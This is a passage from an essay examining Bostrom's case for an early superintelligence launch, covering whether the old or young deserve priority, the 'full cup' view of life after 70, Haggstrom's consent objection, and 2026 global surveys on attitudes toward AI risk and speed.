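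It is hard to decide whether the old or the young are worse off. Judging by years left gives priority to the old and favors an earlier launch, while judging by years lived gives priority to the young, who can wait. Bostrom rejects the second standard with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He thinks that having lived fewer years does not in itself give the 10-year-old a stronger claim to it.

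Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans, which gives the two patients equal claims. In rich countries, he expects people now around 80 to have the shortest total lives, because the very oldest have already outlived most of their generation and the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. Most people are younger than 80, so this standard also gives more weight to the old and favors an earlier launch. In poor countries, where many people die in childhood, he says the overall effect is unclear without detailed calculations.

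The case for a faster launch is weaker on behalf of poor countries than on behalf of the old. Bostrom partly relies on the claim that poor people have fewer years left, but the average person in Niger has more years left than the average person in Japan. Someone who is poor and young has reason to want an early launch, because life is hard now, but also reason to wait, because a safer launch is likely to come within their lifetime. Children who will die of malaria or pneumonia in the next few years have the shortest lives and the strongest claim to priority, but existing drugs and vaccines could help them sooner than superintelligence could.

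Giving priority to the old also indirectly gives some weight to the young people they love, and Bostrom thinks this favors a very slightly later launch.

### If seventy years is a full life

The argument for an early launch is weaker if very long lives are not much better than ordinary ones. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond that adds little. He finds that the best time to launch would be significantly later on this view.

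On this view, success is worth less, because most of the 1,400 years come after a person has already had a full share of 70 years. Young people also become the worst off, since they may still die before 70, and a risky launch threatens them with that loss, which counts as the most serious. Old people have already had their full share, so they have little left to gain and no longer have a strong reason to hurry.

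The cutoff for acceptable risk can depend heavily on how much years after age 70 count. Without AI, a 40-year-old US man can expect to live about 28 of the 30 years before his 70th birthday. If later years counted for nothing and life became no better, abolishing death would give him only about two more years that count, so his cutoff would be 7 percent. If every year counted equally, he would accept a 93 percent risk just to stop his death rate from rising with age.

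A world planner who held this view would care most about places where many people die young. Existing medicine could prevent many of those deaths, so the view supports better health care there more clearly than it supports taking a risk with AI.

Bostrom rejects the full cup view. He thinks it seems plausible because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and dependence. He expects that people would want to keep living if they were healthy and their friends were still alive. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time.

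This is good evidence against the idea that life is worth little after 70, but weaker evidence about life after 700, because the study's questions were about a single year.

Better living conditions also weaken the full cup argument for delay. If AI would greatly improve the years before 70, young people would gain from it even if they placed no value on a longer life. The case for accepting risk would then depend more on quality of life and less on the health gains that produce the highest cutoffs.

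### Who has agreed to the risk

All these calculations let a planner decide for everyone. Haggstrom objects that people should have a say before anyone exposes them to such a risk. Haggstrom accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree may be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but thinks building superintelligence should at least require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Haggstrom also calls Bostrom's silence on consent elitist.

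Someone who favors an early launch can reply that delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could have saved them, taking five years to win consent would let about 310 million people die, or 3.9 percent of humanity. Many of them would die before the vote, though they might have voted for a launch.

The reply shows that waiting for consent would mean more deaths, but not that consent is unnecessary. By the planner's arithmetic, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by about four percentage points. The figure of 310 million deaths also assumes that AI would prevent every death as soon as it was launched.

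The two kinds of death also differ morally. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery supports Haggstrom here, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when refusing the operation will be fatal. But the comparison fails because a surgeon can operate on only the patients who agree, while a launch of superintelligence would put everyone at risk. In a 60–40 vote, the 3.2 billion people on the losing side would either face a risk they had not accepted or lose a chance at a longer life.

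A vote could also produce a different answer from the planner's sum. The world's median age is a little over 30. If everyone voted for the launch date that the table for US men lists as best for their age, more than half would choose to wait about 19 years or longer. An election limited to adults would favor a somewhat shorter wait, but it would exclude children, who stand to lose the most years in an extinction. A planner who adds up expected years gives more weight to old people's urgent need for an early launch than a majority vote does.

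### What surveys say about AI's benefits, risks and speed

In 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup polled adults, more people had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup's own summary, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell 2026), adds that worry is high in Western countries and that trust in AI varies widely.

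People are less positive about AI when asked about its specific effects. Another 37-country survey, by the Pew Research Center, covered more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026 (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). More people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them. Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) also describes pessimism about economic inequality. This is consistent with Gallup's results, since someone can like AI in general and still expect it to eliminate jobs. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often feel both.

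People outside rich countries also worry about AI. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. None of the 15 is a low-income country, so the poll leaves out the places where people are most likely to die young.

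The closest evidence on medical uses is a 2024 survey in 29 countries, in which about half of adults said they would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them and 57 percent said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro 2026, *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*). Both questions are about risks people can usually decline for themselves. Someone might refuse a robot surgeon and still want AI to discover new drugs, or accept the surgeon but refuse any risk of extinction.

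Most of the evidence on how fast people want AI to develop comes from the United States. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, 71 percent of Americans said that AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that 64 percent of US adults wanted an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI and only 5 percent wanted development to go as quickly as possible. These results suggest that a fast launch would lack majority support in the United States. They are weak evidence about the views of people in poorer countries, who might gain more from AI or have to wait longer for its benefits.

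People also disagree about which governments to trust with such decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. In the 2026 survey, people in several countries trusted China more than the United States or the European Union. People willing to accept some risk might still refuse to let a particular foreign government take it for them.

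Attitudes vary far more within countries than between them. In the 29-country survey, differences between countries explained only 5 to 7 percent of the variation. A government that consents on behalf of its citizens will therefore do so for many who disagree, and a planner who gives each nation a single cutoff ignores most of the disagreement.

None of these results shows how large a chance of extinction people would accept for a longer life. To find out, a survey would have to state the risk, the expected gain in years, who would receive it, and how long a safer system would take to build. Even then, the answers might depend heavily on wording, as they do in surveys about much smaller disasters, and answering a survey is not the same as giving consent.
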